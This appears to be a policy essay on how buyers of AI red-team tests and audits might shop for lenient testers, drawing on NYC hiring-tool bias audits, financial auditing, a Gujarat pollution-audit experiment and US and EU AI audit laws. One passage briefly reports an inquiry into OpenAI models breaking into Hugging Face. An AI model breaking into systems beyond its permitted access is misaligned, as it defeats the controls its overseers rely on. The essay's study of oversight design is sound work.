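The closest thing to a test of compliance-driven buyers comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and post a summary of the results online. Bias audits are not red teaming, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor and would rather not publish bad results.

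The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the audit results, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the employer to fix anything.

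This makes *F* high and *B* low. Rejected applicants suffer most of the harm from a biased tool and seldom know about it, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help them win a lawsuit. Breaking the law is cheap because the city rarely catches anyone, though it can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had looked at 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

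If the city catches one violation in 17, even the maximum fine costs a non-compliant employer only about $32,000 a year on average. If publishing a bad ratio adds a 5% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit, publishing it costs $500,000 on average, so an employer that cares only about money will keep the result to itself.

Some employers seem to have withheld audit results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18, including 14 of the 267 employers hiring in New York City. The researchers also cite several audit firms whose clients paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

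A missing report doesn't prove that an employer is hiding something. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an employer can avoid it by treating the tool's score as one of several equally important factors. In an interview quoted by NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants, Ben Fichter said many employers make this kind of argument. His firm, ConductorAI, has audited tools for a few dozen software vendors. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere.

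### Did employers publish only the good results?

*Null Compliance* also offers less convincing, statistical evidence of withholding. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors had said in interviews that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. The researchers thought that employers might be publishing only their better results.

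The later *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 published audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, where 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because each report contains many ratios. The earlier study had 13 different reports, or about 30 ratios per report. At that rate, if the low ratios are scattered at random, about half of reports will contain at least one.

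The published audits may not look much better than the tools that auditors described. If an auditor counts a tool as violating the rule when any group falls below 0.8, about half of the published tools violate it too. Many employers evidently published imperfect results. The auditors' accounts of clients who refused to publish are better evidence of withholding than the ratios are, but they don't show how many refused.

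### How clients treated their auditors

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of whom had carried out these audits. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief: denial ("oh, no, we must have given you the wrong data"), then despair, and finally acceptance of the result. Another said some clients shared little data at first but opened up everything once the early results showed a problem. These clients may have wanted to find the cause, or they may have hoped more data would produce a better number.

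The auditors could do a lot to help their clients. One pointed out that the city's guidance barely covered how to choose the data, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do so. Another auditor's client had no data on gender, so it assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is split that way. Employers did some early audits in-house and argued that a different department counted as independent, which it doesn't in any ordinary sense.

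Gerchick and colleagues found similar leeway in the published reports. A few audits used invented applicants, and some of these gave the applicants random scores. Readers can't learn from such a test how the tool treats real people. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

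Auditors could interpret even the definition of the ratio differently. The law compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits included at least one that did. Auditors had apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 50% of a small group, 45% of a larger one and 38% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.76 if the auditor compares it with the small group, and 0.84 if the auditor leaves the small group out. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this to different readings of the rules and don't accuse the auditors of favouring their clients.

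An audit can follow the rules and still miss disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the system that Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, uses to match people with jobs. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. That gives women an impact ratio of about 0.93, so an audit limited to this comparison, such as those under Local Law 144, would find nothing wrong. A fuller audit of each stage found five disparities, including a ratio of 0.758 in shortlisting for full-time jobs. If the law required only the first comparison, an employer could get a clean report without looking for a lenient auditor.

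There is little sign that employers changed auditors to get better results. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. In almost all of those 13 cases, the employer used the same auditor in both years. This is a small sample, and an employer might keep an auditor because it is lenient. One auditor stated in its reports whether the tool had "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their reports.

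The researchers found no successor to any of the other 12 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Employers who avoided bad news seem to have done so mainly by claiming an exemption or not publishing. If AI red-team reports become compulsory on similar terms, buyers may do the same, and a search for buyers who switched vendors would then miss most of the problem.

### Security reports for corporate customers

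Buyers can also be compliance-driven because their own customers require a report. Many companies won't buy software until the supplier shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the supplier protects customers' data. The supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm. The supplier may lose the sale without the report, but its customers and their users will suffer much of the damage if its security fails. A supplier of AI products that needs a red-team report to win a contract is in nearly the same position.

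The evidence that suppliers seek out easy assessors is much weaker than the evidence from New York. It consists largely of one disputed case and professional opinion, such as Oliver's complaint in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the SOC 2 report has become a "checkbox exercise".

That case concerns Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that audit reports contained conclusions before the period under review had ended, and that they marked security measures as effective without evidence. Delve denies the allegations. It says it doesn't issue the reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and what the whistleblower called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports both sides and treats the claims as unproven.

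The case is poor evidence about demand because the allegations, even if true, wouldn't show whether buyers wanted leniency. Some clients might have been happy with any report that satisfied their customers, while others might have believed they were paying for a real examination, which would make them victims too.

### Buyers with reasons to want a strict test

A bank that uses AI to catch fraud or approve loans pays for many of the tool's mistakes itself. If it keeps the bad loans the tool approves, the defaults reduce its profits. A lender that plans to sell the loans has less to lose. Similarly, in the mortgage market before 2008, the issuers who shopped for ratings were selling the securities to investors. The comparison supports the idea that people want better information about losses they will bear, but it is not evidence about how banks choose red-team vendors. A bank manager with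 a deadline may still prefer a lenient vendor, and the bank has much less at stake when the tool's mistakes harm customers instead.

Public purchasers are less exposed before they sign a contract than after. If a city is choosing between two chatbots and a vendor finds a serious flaw in one, the city can buy the other or ask for a lower price, so *F* is close to zero. A year later, the same finding could mean cancelling a service that officials have publicly praised, and *F* would be much higher. A city that plans to test a system should therefore do so before signing. It should also hire the vendor itself, because when the supplier commissions the report, the supplier is the buyer and the city only reads the result.

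Purchasers may also be able to influence suppliers. Groves and colleagues, in *Going pro?*, call procurement a meaningful lever for getting companies to adopt AI assurance. Requiring reports from suppliers would increase demand for them, but a purchaser that asks only for a clean report would give suppliers a new reason to shop for a lenient vendor.

A company with a famous name has mixed incentives. A chatbot that insults customers or leaks their records will do more damage to a well-known airline than to a little-known firm, so the airline's *B* is high. A bad report about the chatbot will also attract more attention if it becomes public, so the airline's *F* is high too. The airline should want a strict test with private results, and it may then want a milder summary for outsiders. The lawyers who softened security assessments for their clients did something similar.

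There is some evidence that many buyers of AI red teaming want strict private tests. Help Net Security describes OWASP's vendor selection guide as written for security and purchasing staff who have to make decisions under pressure. Besides warning about weak vendors, the guide tells buyers to expect logs that let them replay an attack step by step and tests they can rerun whenever their software changes. These features are useful to a company that plans to fix its system, but would be of little use to one that only wanted a certificate. However, the guide reflects its authors' view of what buyers need, which may differ from what buyers pay for.

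The table ranks these buyers from most to least exposed. The order of the first three is the least certain, because a frontier developer days from launch could easily have more to gain from a clean report than an employer whose audit few people will read.

| Buyer | Finding cost *F* | Borne harm *B* | Reader | Likely form of shopping | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that needs a report to satisfy a rule, when outsiders bear the harm | High if the result is public, because of lawsuits | Low | Regulators and the people affected | Claiming an exemption, withholding the report, choosing favourable data | Good for exemptions, moderate for withholding, little sign of changing auditors |
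| Supplier that needs a report to win customers | High, because of lost sales | Low to medium | Corporate customers | Choosing an easy assessor or a narrow test | Weak: opinion and disputed allegations |
| Frontier developer close to a launch | High, because of delay | Medium to high | Regulators, customers, investors and the public | Short tests, late access, avoiding a strict tester | Good for short tests, weak for a wish for leniency |
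| Company with a famous name | High in public, lower in private | High | Its own managers, sometimes customers | A strict private test and a milder public summary | Indirect, mostly from cybersecurity |
| Public purchaser that tests before signing | Low | Medium | Its own officials | Little before signing, more once the system is in use | Mostly reasoning from incentives |
| Bank testing a system that protects its own money | Medium | High | Its own managers and bank supervisors | Little, unless a manager's interests differ from the bank's | Mostly reasoning from incentives |

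## Which rules on choosing and paying testers would prevent shopping?

A buyer who wants a clean report can choose a vendor known to be lenient, promise a bonus for a clean result, hire several vendors and hide the bad results, replace a vendor that was too strict, or get a finding toned down before anyone else reads it. A rule could target each of these tactics, and lawmakers have begun to adopt the less burdensome ones. The rule with the best evidence takes the choice of tester away from the buyer, but the new American laws on AI audits don't do this.

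### Fees that depend on the result

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a developer may pay its auditor, but no payment may depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

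This rule has almost no downside, since an honest vendor doesn't need a success fee. But vendors would still have a reason to be lenient, because they hope for repeat business. The vendor in the earlier example expected to lose $300,000 by reporting a serious flaw and $200,000 by softening the finding. If the buyer also offered $150,000 for a clean report, the vendor would be $250,000 better off softening it. Banning the bonus would cut that advantage to $100,000 but not eliminate it.

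AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, also has testers disclose financial dependence on a developer. Disclosure lets a reader discount a report from a vendor that gets half its income from one client, but it doesn't make the vendor less dependent. Testers may also need more than fees from developers, and a rule that covered only fees would miss this other support. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that developers bill for, and that OpenAI paid for them.

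### A register of tests

Readers would know about every outside test if buyers had to register each one before it began. Leading medical journals have applied a similar rule since 2005. They refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients, because companies had been publishing only the trials that went well.

A register would help honest buyers too, because they could prove they had run only one test. In the earlier example where half of buyers shopped, it would lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the honest buyer's system had a flaw from 25.6% to 16.7%.

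Each entry would also need to list the version under test, the scope, the level of access and the planned number of days, so that narrow or shortened tests are exposed too. Any changes or early endings would have to be added later. If vendors also had to file entries, a buyer could not leave out a test without the vendor's help.

The main objection to full disclosure is that it could discourage useful private testing, because a company that expects its customers to see every finding may commission fewer strict tests. One compromise would be to register every test but let the buyer keep the results private until it shows any outsider a report on that system. The buyer would then have to disclose every vendor's findings, leaving out the details of working attacks. A buyer that only wanted to learn what to fix would lose little. The register would have to link successive versions of a model,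 or a developer could escape a bad result by renaming the model.

From 2029, California will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to be on a public register, and people will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register will list auditors but not their audits, so it wouldn't show whether a developer had commissioned two audits and published only one. The independence rules also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

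### What US companies must disclose when they change auditors

A US listed company that changes auditors must file a notice, called Form 8-K, within four business days. Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what goes in it. The company must disclose:

- whether the old auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed;
- whether either of its last two reports contained a bad opinion or a warning;
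- whether the board or its audit committee approved the change;
- any disagreement in the last two years that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not resolved it.

A company that changes auditors must ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the change, and must file the letter. In 1988, the SEC defined opinion shopping and, in the same release, added a rule aimed at it. A company must now disclose whether, before the hire, it consulted the new auditor about how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion the auditor might give.

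The American evidence of opinion shopping since then comes from companies subject to these rules, so disclosure did not end the practice. One reason is that a company doesn't have to explain why it changed auditors. It has to report disagreements, but it can avoid having one by leaving before the auditor reaches a conclusion. The rule on prior consultation covers only the firm the company later hires. If a company did what Broadview did and sounded out several firms before one agreed with it, it would not have to disclose the earlier refusals. And a company that gets its audit firm to replace a strict partner hasn't changed audit firms, so it files nothing.

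The notice is also a weak signal of shopping, because most changes are made for other reasons. By Lennox's figures, five out of six dismissals were not shopping.

Disclosure may still have reduced shopping, since nobody knows how much there would have been without it. Lennox found shopping in the United States and under Britain's looser rules, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to measure the effect of the rule. The filings have helped researchers, who used the dismissal dates and reported disagreements to work out which auditor changes looked like shopping.

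A similar rule for AI would have to define a change of tester, because developers often use several vendors at once. It could apply whenever a vendor that tested one version of a system does not test the next. The buyer would give its reason for the change and the vendor would write its own letter, and confidentiality terms could not block either one. The notice should also give the date of the change and the severity of the vendor's last findings. In auditing, the suspicious changes came late in the year, and the AI equivalent would be a change shortly before a launch.

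### Reports that reach the regulator and the buyer together

If the vendor has to send its report to a regulator and the buyer at the same time, the buyer can't hide it from the regulator. The buyer can still dispute the findings, but the regulator will know what the vendor originally wrote.

That protection is weaker if the vendor and the buyer can agree on the wording beforehand, as some lawyers and security firms did with cybersecurity reports. A regulator would therefore need the first draft as well as the final report. It could then see how often a vendor downgraded findings from serious to moderate after the buyer had read them.

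This rule may also make buyers less candid with their testers, so it suits reports meant to persuade an outsider. A buyer could still commission a separate private test to learn what to fix, provided that test appeared on the register.

### The Gujarat experiment

The rules discussed so far still let the buyer choose a lenient vendor at the outset. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly selected group of plants and kept it for the others.

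In the selected group, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accuracy, judged by whether their measurements matched the back-check. Unlike a success fee, this extra pay did not depend on whether the result was good or bad for the plant.

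Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the selected group also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

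This is much stronger evidence than anything from financial auditing, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system and the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones. It also shows that more honest reports can reduce the harm itself.

But the experiment tested several rules together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Random assignment may not be enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee and no client to please could still save money by inventing a plausible reading instead of visiting the plant. The back-checks dealt with that problem. Without them, a version for AI might stop vendors from being lenient but still let them skimp on testing.

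Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied these lessons to AI in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI companies accountable unless the institutions around them are carefully designed, including how auditors are selected and funded.

### Back-checks for red teaming

Two honest red teams may find different flaws in the same system, so a second test that turns up something new doesn't prove that the first vendor was lenient. Pollution inspections are easier to check this way, because two measurements of the same chimney should be similar. Instead of repeating red-team tests, a regulator could plant flaws in systems, much as a LessWrong commenter suggested, and count how many each vendor found.

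The regulator wouldn't need many planted flaws to tell a strict vendor from a lenient one. Suppose, as before, that a strict vendor finds 80% of serious flaws and a lenient one finds 30%, and that each is tested on ten planted flaws. If the regulator passes vendors that find at least six, it will wrongly fail the strict vendor about 3% of the time and wrongly pass the lenient one about 5% of the time.

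Waiting for real incidents would take far longer. Suppose half of systems have a serious flaw and one missed flaw in ten leads to an incident. After ten tests, the lenient vendor would still have a 70% chance of an incident-free record, compared with 90% for the strict one. A vendor producing two reports a year would take five years to build that uninformative record.

Vendors may recognise planted flaws, or may search harder when they suspect the regulator is watching. The regulator would therefore have to mix the flaws into ordinary work and keep inventing new ones.

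The Gujarat results also suggest a cheaper check. Auditors who wanted to please a plant reported its emissions as just under the limit. If red-team vendors soften their findings, suspiciously many findings should have severity scores just below the level that counts as serious. A regulator could look for this pattern once vendors used the same severity scale.

### What assigning testers would cost

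Cost is probably the smallest obstacle to paying testers from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a rough price range for the lightest audit, and two assessments a year at the top of that range would cost $1.2 million. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could pay that amount into the fund using about 0.04% of its yearly AI spending. The fund would have to cover testers' computing as well as their fees, or they would still need credits from the developer.

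Delay could cost more. If assigning a vendor and clearing its staff to handle an unreleased model took ten extra days, the wait would cost $2.5 million at $250,000 a day, the figure used earlier for a developer in a hurry. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by assigning a vendor for several years instead of for each test. The vendor would then know the developer's systems, and the developer could not threaten to drop it. In Korea, compulsory retention protected lenient auditors that companies had picked themselves. That danger would be smaller if the regulator initially chose the vendor.

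A random draw also needs a pool of qualified vendors. A firm that is good at testing customer-service agents may know nothing about biological weapons, and few firms specialise in some of the gravest risks. If only two vendors can do a job, the regulator has little to randomise and the developer can guess which one it will get. A specialist may also have worked for the developer already.

South Korea assigns auditors on a large scale. Listed companies that have chosen their own auditor for six years must accept one designated by the financial regulator for the next three. Companies still pay the designated auditor directly, and have complained about higher fees. A company can't easily refuse a designated auditor, so somebody has to control the price. One advantage of the fixed fee used in Gujarat is that it does this.

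The body that assigns testers could favour lenient ones, perhaps because the government wants its country's companies to launch quickly. This risk is a reason to publish the assignment method and the results of the back-checks. It is a weaker reason to let developers choose their own testers, because developers have a direct interest in the result.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to write such rules into US federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action as of early September.

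The bill would create two kinds of outside check. Large frontier developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, not only whether it had followed its framework.

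The bill bans result-dependent pay only in its rules for the yearly audit. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who could easily add the same ban.

The reporting rules for IVOs are stricter than those for the yearly auditor. The yearly auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the government. An IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. The opinion would also go to the government, creating a record of an argument that buyers and vendors now have in private. The section on IVOs does not forbid them to show the developer a draft first.

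An IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its scope, access or information, which addresses the problem of narrow tests whose summaries omit the exclusions. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This is close to a back-check, but the bill doesn't specify who would choose or pay the IVO that carried it out.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. But the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO worried about its licence would therefore have a reason to document the problems it found.

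Other provisions would make shopping harder to prevent. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, firms might refuse such work or be unable to insure it. But with lawsuits largely ruled out, deterrence would depend mostly on licensing. Based on the earlier arithmetic on incidents, that would take years to work unless the Under Secretary regularly ordered repeat assessments.

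The developer would still choose its own IVO, and Sections 3 to 5, which cover regulations, reporting and verification, do not require it to explain a change of IVO. The government would learn about a change, since the developer must name its current IVO after each assessment, but not the reason for it. Congress may not need to amend the bill to close this gap, because the Under Secretary could require additional information in that same filing and could use this power to demand a reason and a letter from the departing IVO.

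The bill also does not create a register of ordinary red-team engagements. Developers would have to publish the extent to which they used third parties to assess a new model, a looser requirement than naming each one. An IVO could ask to see reports from other vendors, because the developer must give it all the information reasonably necessary for its work. A developer that had shopped among red-team vendors might then have to explain the unfavorable reports to its IVO, though probably not to the public.

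### State laws and the EU code

The table compares the federal bill with three state laws.

| Rule | FRONTIER Act, IVOs | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a tester? | Very large ones | Large ones | Large ones | No | No |
| Is result-dependent pay banned? | Left to regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to each IVO's conflict policy |
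| Must buyers list every engagement? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Must buyers explain a change of tester? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does the regulator get the report when the buyer does? | Yes | No, a redacted copy later | No, a redacted copy later | No | No |
| Does a third party choose and pay? | No | No | No | No | No |

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit similar to the federal one, starting in 2028, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If the developer parts with an auditor before the report is finished, that deadline never takes effect. The developer must still get an audit that year, but the public won't learn about the earlier attempt.

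The federal bill could also displace the Illinois law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws targeted by the bill's pre-emption clause. Congress would then replace an existing mandate with a similar audit and, for the largest developers, the tougher IVO rules.

In California, hiring an independent verification organization (IVO) is voluntary. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and the auditor register on September 9, 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must draw up criteria for designating IVOs by 2028. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses. If a company is later sued over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not decide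 it.

Connecticut also connects verification to lawsuits. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs from October 2027 until March 2031. A company can use its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. The company loses this benefit if it misled the IVO or ignored a required fix. The state may withdraw its approval of an IVO if a weakness in the IVO's methods allowed a verified model to cause the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent.

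If verification helps developers in court, they are more willing to volunteer for it, but they also have more reason to seek a lenient IVO. In Connecticut, each organization applying to be an IVO proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk and its own measures. If the state approves five different definitions, a developer could choose the IVO whose definition is easiest to meet, even if every IVO follows its own rules. The state can prevent this by holding all applicants to a common minimum.

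Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, along with any available reports from independent evaluators. They must explain their choice of evaluator or justify not using one. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to a duty to explain a change of evaluator, although a developer can probably justify almost any qualified firm on technical grounds. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a developer that had chosen a lenient evaluator could not count on being tested only by that one.

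### Should verifiers compete for developers?

The case for IVOs depends on competition. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and requires to meet its safety goals. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a related scheme that Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters think legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They expect private verifiers to be closer to the technology and to have to keep improving to stay in business.

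In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a government wrote one detailed test into law, developers could keep passing it for years after it became obsolete.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which could reward low standards. It favours requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

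Supporters of licensing can reply that if the government sets the safety goal and closes down verifiers that miss it, verifiers can compete on price and method but not on leniency. They can also point to reputation. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the state laws, cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor.

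The evidence from other industries favours the critics on this point. Chile's vehicle inspection stations became more lenient when a competitor arrived, even though leniency put their licences at risk. Arthur Andersen's reputation didn't stop it from approving Enron's accounts. The risk of losing a licence deters leniency only if the verifier expects the government to notice, and a catastrophic flaw in an AI model may stay hidden longer than a faulty exhaust.

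But this is an argument against letting developers choose their IVOs, and IVOs can compete without that. The auditors in Gujarat were still private. A government could license several IVOs with different methods, assign them to developers, and give more work to those that found the most planted flaws. They would then compete to be strict and inventive, because their customer would be the government. Supporters of regulatory markets could accept this and keep most of their case, though they might reasonably doubt that an agency would judge the results well.

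The government would also have to choose the right way to reward regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying private regulators, using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when successful ones are copied. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays unless it discovers that the regulator missed something it should have caught.

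The bounty works badly, though it sounds tougher, because companies adjust to the regulator they face. A company with a strict regulator behaves safely, so the regulator catches nothing and earns no bounty. A lax regulator also catches nothing, even though its company cuts corners, but it has spent less on looking.

Suppose strict testing costs $100,000 more than lax testing, and the reward is $500,000. If companies adjust fully, neither regulator collects the reward, and the strict one is $100,000 worse off. Suppose instead that the government pays both the reward, but discovers 40% of the lax regulator's misses and withholds the reward in those cases. The lax regulator loses $200,000 on average, so the strict one ends up $100,000 better off. If the government discovered fewer than 20% of the misses, lax testing would be more profitable.
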